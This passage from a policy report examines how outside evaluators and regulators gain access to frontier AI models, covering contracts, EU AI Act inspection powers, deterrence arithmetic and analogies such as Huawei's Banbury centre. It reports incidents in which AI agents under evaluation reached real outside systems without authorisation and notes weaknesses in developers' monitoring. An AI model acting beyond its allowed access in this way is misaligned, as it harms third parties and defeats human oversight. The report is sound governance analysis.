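- It had tightened its controls on internet access. In its incident report it had promised that staff would have to justify such access each time, instead of granting it by default.
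- It now monitored tests as they ran. The aim was to flag or block an agent's actions when they went beyond the task.
- It had reassessed how it designed tests and the environments they ran in. This was to include checks that each task could be solved in the intended way.

These changes address the failures that AISI found, and AISI described them as only a first phase. It disclosed its mistakes in more detail than most companies would. The account is AISI's own, so an outside review would be better evidence that the changes work. AISI and Anthropic said they planned to involve METR in reviewing the incident.

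The pause kept Britain's main testing body from running its riskiest hacking tests for about two months, just as models were getting better at hacking. The body kept working in safer settings, and on September 28 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A government that relied on a single state host would lose more from such a pause, because no other body would have the weights.

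### Why government institutes want enclaves

Government institutes could become hosts themselves, but they also have reasons to want enclaves. Most of their tests run on models that developers control, and an enclave could replace a developer's promise not to keep logs. AISI took part in the 2024 trial with GPT-2, and Singapore's institute used its own private prompts in the Gemini pilot.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the software in both trials. The two organizations plan to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, including for national security reasons, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and guidance. The announcement names OpenMined's software but doesn't commit CAISI to using enclaves,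 and it reports no test of a commercial model.

A government could also run an enclave in its own guarded building. That would keep classified questions from the developer, but it would expose the model's weights to physical attacks by the government, which has the experts and possibly the motive to carry them out.

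## Contracts and legal powers that give auditors access

A contract can forbid the developer to read the institute's questions, or forbid the institute to pass on what it learns about the model. A court can award damages if either breaches the contract, but the contract doesn't make a breach technically impossible. A law can also require a developer to give an auditor access to its models against the developer's wishes, which an enclave cannot do.

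### The terms of an evaluation contract

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum have developed a common set of terms called AEF-1. One member, SecureBio, tests models for biological knowledge that could be misused, and has published how it applies AEF-1. Its position is close to that of the institute with the pathogen questions.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods and accepts no funding that depends on the results. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge some risk, it says so in its public report. These terms help make the scope of an audit adequate, but they don't require developers to grant the access. SecureBio must also trust the developer about which version it received.

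A confidentiality clause lists what each side must keep secret, from whom and for how long. SecureBio withholds the answers and scoring information as well as its questions, even when it runs a private test for a developer, and it reports only summary figures, so that the developer cannot pick out particular tasks to train on.

Under a promise not to log the questions, the developer keeps no record that it could misuse. A promise not to train on the questions still lets the developer keep them. SecureBio's published practices include only the promise not to train.

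SecureBio also looks for signs that a developer has trained on its tests. It keeps some tasks as a holdout set, which it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on that set with its scores on the other tasks. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 300 ordinary questions correctly, but only 65 percent of 300 equally hard holdout questions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 300), or about 3.6 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is very unlikely to be chance, though a gap of 3 points easily could be. If the developer hosts the model, the holdout questions pass through its machines too. A developer that logged and trained on both sets would raise both scores together, and the comparison would miss it.

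Security clauses set out how the evaluator must protect passwords, records and access keys. According to the evaluator METR (2026), attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. The March theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards. A contract can reduce that risk by requiring a separate, expiring key for each test and prompt notice of any breach.

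A liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other. Small evaluators need one because a single leak could cost a developer more than the evaluator will ever earn. But a cap binds only the parties that agreed to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic and its partner could agree in advance how to share the cost of such an accident, but their agreement would not limit claims by the owners of the affected systems.

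### Control over publication

The public depends most on the clause that specifies who controls the final report. Anthropic and METR worked under several versions of that clause in the autumn of 2026.

METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but an evaluator that knows about a veto may soften its draft before anyone asks, and a list of redactions would not reveal that.

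Anthropic announced better terms for evaluators on October 15. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of this information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the details. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic gave up its veto and may redact only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was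 justified.

Yet Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in a larger study that METR published three weeks later. That study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

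| Arrangement | What the evaluator could examine | What the developer could remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review |
| METR's assessment, November 5 | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic's terms, announced October 15 | Roughly what its own risk teams can use | Material in preset categories |
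| SecureBio's practice | A near-final version and, if the developer agrees, one without safeguards | Confidential business information, but not bad results |

The review based on a single document was published in full, while the study based on extensive internal data was published without much of its evidence. An evaluator that sees more secrets has more to leave out, so deeper access does not automatically give the public more to check.

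A redaction statement is a partial remedy. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on what was missing, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements at least let readers know how much they have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see. SecureBio makes similar statements and gives developers no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

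### What unpublished material revealed

METR's October review shows what an evaluator can learn from a report that the public sees only in part. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

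The internal report also contained examples, omitted from the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone testing the finished model through an API could not have learned this, because it concerns the company's procedures. But METR described its review as relatively lightweight, and it used only Anthropic's report. METR could therefore find weaknesses in the company's argument but could not search its records for anything the argument had omitted.

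The November study went further. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

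The public statement was therefore consistent with the private estimate but left out how close it was. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public version would have had much less reason to raise this possibility.

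Access to private material has also led METR to disagree more openly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. After seeing additional non-public material, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Preparing for an outside reader can also uncover problems. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of the four incidents described above. Its staff found the fourth only in August, when they were gathering files for METR and came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. METR had not yet read the files. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, and Claude reviewed those and found no other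 case as serious.

### What happens when the developer ends the agreement

A developer that grants access by contract can usually end it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company. Anthropic gave up its veto a month after the essay appeared, which answers part of the criticism, but the point about revocation still stands. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though a bank cannot dismiss its examiner.

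A well-written termination clause could narrow the difference. It could require several months' notice and allow the evaluator to finish and publish work already under way and to announce that its access has ended. Anthropic would then lose some public trust if it dismissed METR after a bad report. The clause could not make the company renew the agreement or offer the same terms again. Terms can also fall short of what a company has announced, as Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's November agreements did.

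Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supplies. The law requires at least some of the scrutiny in those three fields.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such a power for AI. Since August 2, 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can do this only if the documents it has obtained are not enough to show whether a developer is complying with the Act, or if it wants to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It may talk to the developer before requesting access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

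The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. Article 2 lets the Commission request access to:

- the model through an API, or from inside the company
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the state of the system while someone is using it, including the ability to change it
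- anything else that the developer's employees can reach

The developer must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. It could therefore hardly satisfy the Commission with a model whose filters refused nearly all the pathogen questions, as Claude Fable 5's did for Vals AI. As written, these powers give the Commission a stronger guarantee of scope than any private contract described above.

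They also help inspectors check that the model they test is the one customers use. Inspectors who can reach both the weights and the hosting infrastructure could hash the weights they test and compare the result with a hash of the weights on the machines that serve customers. The Commission may specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions" of access, which seems broad enough to let it ask for an enclave. The regulation does not mention enclaves or attestation.

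To protect its tests, the Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as confidentiality and the integrity of the evaluation require. AISI had asked developers to do this voluntarily. Inspectors with access to the infrastructure could look for forbidden logs, but they would have to know where to look, because the network, the storage system or a debugging tool could make a copy as easily as the program that runs the model.

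Switching off the logs also removes a safeguard. In AISI's July incident, agents acted against real people and organisations for up to three days before the institute noticed. A developer watching its own logs might have noticed sooner. If the Commission switches off the developer's monitoring during a hacking test, it needs good monitoring of its own.

For developers, the weakest point is the secrecy of the weights. Article 2 mentions access to weights but leaves open whether inspectors would study them on the developer's machines or take a copy away. A copy in Brussels would give thieves another target. The US government might also forbid an American developer to hand one over, just as its June 2026 order stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. The developer would then have to disobey either the US or the EU, or leave the European market.

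### Who the Commission's experts may be

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. Under Article 3, it must judge their independence by looking at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

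If applied strictly, this test would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. METR has had agreements with several of the leading developers, and SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release and works with Anthropic. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so they don't automatically disqualify an evaluator. The test's effect will depend largely on how the Commission treats evaluators that developers have paid.

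The experts must also protect what they see. The Commission must assess their security procedures before appointing them, and the experts must maintain those procedures throughout the appointment. They are subject to the AI Act's confidentiality rules and to the EU treaty article that binds EU officials to professional secrecy even after they leave. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

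Under Article 4, the Commission usually chooses experts through an open call, from which it can build a standing list. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement. A developer's objection is grounds for dismissing an expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. When access depends on a private contract instead, the developer can refuse it by declining to sign.

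### European fines and models still in the laboratory

A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the offence or, if the offence continues, from the day it ends. Each request for access restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

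In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and initial signs of an infringement. A developer about to launch a major product might fear this more than a fine years later.

It is less clear whether these powers cover unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had hacked outside systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the research exemption excludes such testing from the law.

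The lawyers have a reasonable case based on the text. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and testing an early version looks like development. But the exemption depends on what the company uses the model for. A company that has an unreleased model run its internal systems for months is doing more than prototyping, although it could reply that all its work is research and development. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand employee-level access to a model on sale but have no power to evaluate a stronger one that the same company has not released. The argument may soon be tested, because the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026).

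### Audit duties in the United States

American law has nothing comparable in force. Illinois comes closest with SB 315, which it adopted in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028.

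The SAFE AI Act, a federal bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving the owners of hacked systems a clearer claim than they have now. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It also reports that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not begin before July 2028.

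| Legal basis | Who examines the developer | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | When it has grounds | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | Every year | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | While stationed inside the company | Discussion draft |

A yearly audit suits questions that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it suits individual models less well. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November, so an annual auditor could arrive after several versions had already been replaced. Evaluators stationed inside the company could follow each version. However, they would work for the government that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and a developer might reasonably ask how else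 that government would use what they learned.

### When a fine deters hidden logging

In economists' simple model of deterrence, a developer gains G by cheating and faces a penalty F with probability p. Its average return from cheating is G − pF, so the penalty deters it only if pF is greater than G. Doubling the chance of discovery deters cheating as much as doubling the fine.

Take a developer with a turnover of €30 billion that secretly logs the Commission's questions after an order to stop. The largest possible fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €900 million. Suppose that knowing the questions would let it pass a test it might otherwise fail, and so avoid a delay worth €45 million. All these numbers are illustrative:

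| Chance of discovery and a full fine | Expected fine | Is a €45 million gain worth the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €9 million | Yes |
| 5% | €45 million | Break-even |
| 20% | €180 million | No |

A one-in-twenty chance of paying the maximum fine of 3 percent would be enough to cancel the gain, but the actual fine could be lower. If the developer expected a tenth of the maximum, €90 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50 percent to outweigh the gain.

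The probability is hard to estimate because the evidence of hidden logging is on the developer's own machines. It probably depends on how many people know. If ten employees knew and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If half of these reports led to a fine, p would be about 9 percent, enough to deter the developer at the maximum fine but not at the smaller one. The probability would be much lower if one engineer acted alone.

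The calculation also assumes that somebody weighs the costs. Many systems keep logs by default, so a developer could record the questions because nobody remembered to change a setting. A large fine gives the company a reason to check its settings, but it cannot deter an unintentional breach. A company also doesn't always decide as a single person would. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may have left before the company is fined five years later.

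The 3 percent fine protects only the Commission's evaluations. If a developer secretly logged SecureBio's questions, SecureBio would have to sue for breach of contract and prove its losses. Writing new questions might cost a few hundred thousand euros. If damages were €300,000 and the chance of discovery were 5 percent, the expected penalty would be €15,000, which is trivial for a large developer. SecureBio seems to plan for this, since it says its procedures are robust to harmful misuse even if a firm breaks its contract.

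### When a small evaluator leaks

The same condition leads to a worse result when the evaluator holds the valuable secret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nonprofit evaluator receives a copy of a model's weights under a contract that caps the evaluator's liability at €2 million, and that a leak would cost the developer €1 billion.

Better security would cost the evaluator €300,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2 percent to 1 percent. That reduction is worth €10 million a year to the developer (0.01 × €1 billion), or 33 times what the security costs. But an evaluator that cared only about money would not buy it, because it would save the evaluator only €20,000 a year in expected damages (0.01 × €2 million).

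Removing the cap would change little. If the evaluator owned €3 million in total, it could lose no more than that before going bankrupt, so its expected saving would rise only from €20,000 to €30,000. Deliberate leaks are even harder to deter with damages. A contract that lets the developer sue the evaluator for €2 million would do little to deter an employee of the evaluator whom a rival offered €10 million.

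Evaluators also care about their reputations and missions, and a nonprofit that leaked a model would probably never receive another. The threat of prison can deter an individual who has no money to lose. But the arithmetic suggests that security duties in such a contract protect the developer better than damages do. The developer can specify the measures it wants, pay for them and inspect them before it sends anything. In this example, it should be willing to spend the €300,000 itself.

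### What a penalty cannot undo

Payment cannot recover stolen weights. A court can order someone to delete a file but cannot confirm that no other copy exists, and Meta could not recall its LLaMA weights once they were on BitTorrent. In the example above, the evaluator's full €2 million would cover 0.2 percent of the developer's loss, and it would not help members of the public if criminals used the model.

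Leaked tests are easier to replace. The institute can retire the exposed questions and write new ones, though it can then no longer compare new scores with old ones. Replacing questions doesn't help if they were based on intelligence reports, because a developer or thief who has read them still knows whatever they reveal.

An outside thief has also signed no contract. Laws against hacking and the theft of trade secrets apply to outsiders in principle, but the authorities can enforce them only if they can identify and reach the thief. A foreign intelligence service may face almost no chance of punishment. If that chance were 0.1 percent and the weights were worth €100 million to the thief, the penalty would have to exceed €100 billion to deter the theft.

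## How regulators inspect secret code and records in other industries

Regulators and courts have long made companies show secret code and records to outsiders, usually without cryptographic proof that the outsiders are seeing the right material. The arrangements in telecoms, futures trading, banking, gambling and litigation differ in who may look, what they may take away, what happens to someone who leaks, and whether the inspector can tell that the material is what the company actually uses. For AI models, verifying this is the problem of model identity. A British centre for inspecting Chinese network equipment worked on a similar problem for most of a decade.

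### Who inspected Huawei's code, and where

British phone and broadband companies use network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. The government worried that the Chinese state might be able to use a weakness in the equipment to read customers' traffic or shut down part of a network. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. The centre's staff searched Huawei's products for weaknesses and could read the source code, the instructions engineers write that software tools turn into a working program. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its inspectors.

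In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned the centre's independence and recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, employ the inspectors instead. The National Security Adviser's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013), rejected the idea for practical reasons. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone who was not an employee. The inspectors remained Huawei employees, but the review recommended that GCHQ take the lead in choosing senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre. Apollo similarly argues for embedded AI evaluators on the grounds that people with an employee's access see more.

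The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, the network operators, Huawei and the evaluation centre. If members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The board agreed unanimously on its 2018 and 2019 reports, which makes their criticisms of Huawei more credible.

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All of them needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave. Another failed the following year. Government security teams judged the building secure enough for the work, and Huawei's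 headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code.

The inspectors reported each weakness to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details until British networks were protected, as they did in 2019. Board members could not share what they received without the owner's written consent, unless a court or the law required it. The board's terms of reference set no penalty for a leak, so the main protections were vetting and the prospect of losing a clearance and a career.

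Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. Their audit for the 2018 report found only minor problems, such as a missing record that the NCSC had approved the list of products to test. But the audit did not cover the quality of the testing, or who could enter the building or log in to its systems. The NCSC itself reviewed the centre's technical competence.

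### Matching the inspected code to the running software

Huawei's engineers in China put source code through a series of tools, a process called a build, to produce the program, or binary, that operators ran on their networks. The inspectors in Banbury read the source code. If it did not match the binary, they could miss a weakness in the equipment even if they read the code perfectly.

The NCSC wanted the centre to build each product from the source code and compare the result with Huawei's release, much as outsiders can rebuild an enclave's software. It called this test "binary equivalence", because small differences were acceptable if the two programs were equivalent.

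The first obstacle was that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the inspectors only some of the code in its repositories, even though the inspectors had top clearance and the company was generally cooperative. By December 2017 Huawei had delivered everything again, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

Huawei and the centre then tried to rebuild four products from different product lines. After considerable effort on all sides, they succeeded with one. The board therefore reported in 2018 that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks. It expected the other three to be rebuilt within months and all remaining products by the middle of 2020.

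A year later the position was little better. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explained that no operator had been able to install the one rebuilt version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks didn't have. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but the centre had not finished checking them. It had found several reasons why the builds were so hard to repeat:

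- The machines that Huawei used were not clean at the start of a build, and many contained leftovers from earlier ones.
- Some tools could produce different programs from the same code, or changed their output according to the machine's settings.
- Components with the same version number had significant differences.
- The centre could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments.

The board concluded that until Huawei fixed its build process, nobody could be confident that the centre had examined the code behind the software in British networks. It doubted that continuing the matching exercise was useful. The centre and the NCSC thought it would be better for Huawei to redesign the process from scratch.

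The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and poor engineering is enough to explain them. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. That claim goes further than the NCSC's judgement, which concerned only the defects it had identified. Inspectors who cannot match the running program to the code they reviewed cannot rule out a backdoor in the program.

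The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had verified eight builds, though each still needed a special project. Huawei also kept several versions of each product in use. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators, and it had no evidence that any of them matched what Huawei sold elsewhere. Huawei met the NCSC's test for eight builds during 2020 and promised to meet it for every official release sold to British network operators from that December. It therefore took roughly nine years from the centre's opening to show, for a handful of builds, that the inspectors had examined the right code.

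### What deep access achieved and how it ended

Reading the code still revealed many problems. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. In a base station's software, it found lines that made a supposedly safe memory function behave like an unsafe one, so code that appeared to use the safe function lacked its protection. The older of two versions of the software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one had only six, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. An evaluator who could only send messages to the equipment would have struggled to find these problems.

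The centre had no power to fix the problems it found. Huawei relied on an old operating system whose maker was about to end normal support, and no one began replacing it in the networks until 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. By December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board could not get a detailed plan.

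The centre also had trouble buying testing equipment after the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British business. In November 2020 it moved into a separate company, still owned by Huawei, to escape the blacklist. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) adds that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board objected, since an inspector is only partly independent if its choices depend on a contract with the company it inspects.

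By then, new American restrictions were forcing Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC doubted that it could give enough assurance about some of the redesigned products. In July 2020 the UK government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

The culture secretary decided in 2021 to stop publishing the annual report, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, which cites The Telegraph. The government has since ended the oversight committee's work and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers now want wider powers to exclude suppliers, which would let them ban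 one without publicly naming it. Operators may still receive findings, but outsiders can no longer judge how well the inspection works.

### How American regulators lost the argument over trading code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, wanted access to the source code of firms that trade automatically. Its interest came from the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost and regained 1,000 points within 20 minutes, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). A firm's trading code is valuable largely because it is secret, since anyone who read it might copy the strategy or trade against it.

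In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The rule would have required firms to keep their code in a repository and produce it for inspection without a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can contest before a judge. CFTC staff could have requested the code without a vote by the commissioners, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal*. The rule would also have covered firms not yet registered with the CFTC, even if they held no customers' money.

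At the CFTC's meeting, Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo asked whether code deserved the higher protection of a subpoena requirement. The official in charge of market oversight replied by citing the CFTC's existing powers to inspect records, according to DSG (2015). Treating code as another business record is reasonable, but trading firms objected that code on government servers would be vulnerable to hackers, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016).

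The CFTC offered a compromise in November 2016. The agency could obtain code only by subpoena or "special call", and the commissioners would have to approve either. The chairman, Timothy Massad, argued that this gave the CFTC no more than the tools it already had for other traders. The CFTC also pointed to its legal duty of confidentiality and its existing data security.

Giancarlo voted against the compromise, which changed who approved a request for code. His *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) repeated his warning that the repository undid any good the rule might achieve. SIFMA's *CFTC Open Meeting on Supplemental Reg AT Proposal* records two objections he made at the meeting. He said the special call was a way around the subpoena process, and he complained that the rule did not say how staff should handle, return or destroy the code and did not stop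 them from sharing it with the CFTC's enforcement division.

Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and the proposal never took effect. The CFTC withdrew it in June 2020 by three votes to two. Its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rules out compelling firms to hand over code without a subpoena. The same day, the commissioners proposed three principles for exchanges to follow to prevent disruption from electronic trading, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). This approach regulates how algorithms behave on an exchange, so it doesn't require anyone to read their code.

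Regulation AT therefore failed because of the fear of a leak, before any inspection had taken place. Clear rules for reading the code at the firm's offices and deleting any copies would have answered several objections, though perhaps not the constitutional one. Staff investigating a crash would also have needed to know which version of the code was running at the time, and with what settings. AI developers can likewise object that their weights might leak from government servers if the European Commission asks for them.

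### Bank examiners and the information they keep

Bank supervisors have the routine access that the CFTC could not get. The largest American banks have government examiners assigned to them year-round, many of whom work on site. The examiners can ask for loan files, internal models and board papers without going to court. A bank that refuses risks losing its right to operate.

The examiners' reports, their ratings of the bank and their correspondence with it are "confidential supervisory information". It belongs to the regulator, and even the bank needs permission to show it to most outsiders. Under a rule like this, an AI company would have no veto over disclosure, so the two sides would not have to negotiate redactions as METR and Anthropic did. But the public learns little and has to trust the regulator's judgement.

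Unlike the inspectors in Banbury, examiners take copies back to their own agencies. The trading firms had reason to worry about government servers. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had gained access to its email, including sensitive information about banks' finances. The intruders had been reading messages for more than a year. Some large banks reportedly cut back what they sent the agency electronically, though they could not opt out of its supervision.

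Individuals have leaked too. In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed confidential documents to a former colleague who had moved to Goldman Sachs. Both men pleaded guilty to minor offences and received probation and small fines. Goldman, which could have profited from the leak, paid $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. Penalizing the firm more heavily seems sensible because it gives a rival company a reason to refuse leaked material.

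Regulators with broad access can still judge poorly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not made it fix the ones they found.

### Checking the software in a slot machine

Casino regulators have a simpler way to check that the software in use is the software that was approved. A manufacturer submits a new slot machine and its source code to the regulator's laboratory or to an independent one, such as Gaming Laboratories International. The laboratory checks that the random numbers and payouts follow the rules and records a hash of the approved program. An inspector on the casino floor can later compute the hash of the program inside a machine and compare it with the recorded one. A manufacturer or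 casino caught using unapproved software can lose its licence.

The check works because the inspector can open the machine and because every copy of the game runs the same program. But it can fail if someone tampers with the inspector's equipment. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged the devices that the board's agents used to test machines, so that the machines they tested would pay out after a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. Harris also used his knowledge of secret code to predict the numbers in keno, a lottery-style game. He was caught in 1995 after an accomplice tried to collect a $100,000 prize in Atlantic City, and went to prison.

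Searching staff at the laboratory door would not have stopped the keno fraud, because Harris carried the secret out in his head. Checking that hashes match also doesn't detect flaws that the laboratory missed. In 2014 a casino in St Louis discovered that a gang was filming the spins of older machines and calculating when to press the button. The gang had not altered the machines, so the machines' software would have passed the check.

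### Reading an opponent's code in a lawsuit

Litigation has the most detailed rules for the inspection room, because the inspector works for the owner's opponent. A company that sues a rival for copying its software may need to read the rival's source code, and judges issue protective orders to control how it does so. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for patent cases. Under it, the owner puts the code on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or any other network. The other side's lawyers and experts cannot copy the code to a device. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions that they reasonably need for the case, but they cannot ask for copies just to read the code elsewhere.

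The owner learns the name of each outside expert in advance and can object. The order also bars people who have seen certain technical secrets from helping to write patents in the same field for two years, since they cannot be expected to forget what they read. A judge can punish violations with costs or contempt of court. Samsung's lawyers failed to black out part of an expert report before giving it to their client, which revealed the confidential terms of Apple's licences. The court made the law firm pay about $2 million in costs.

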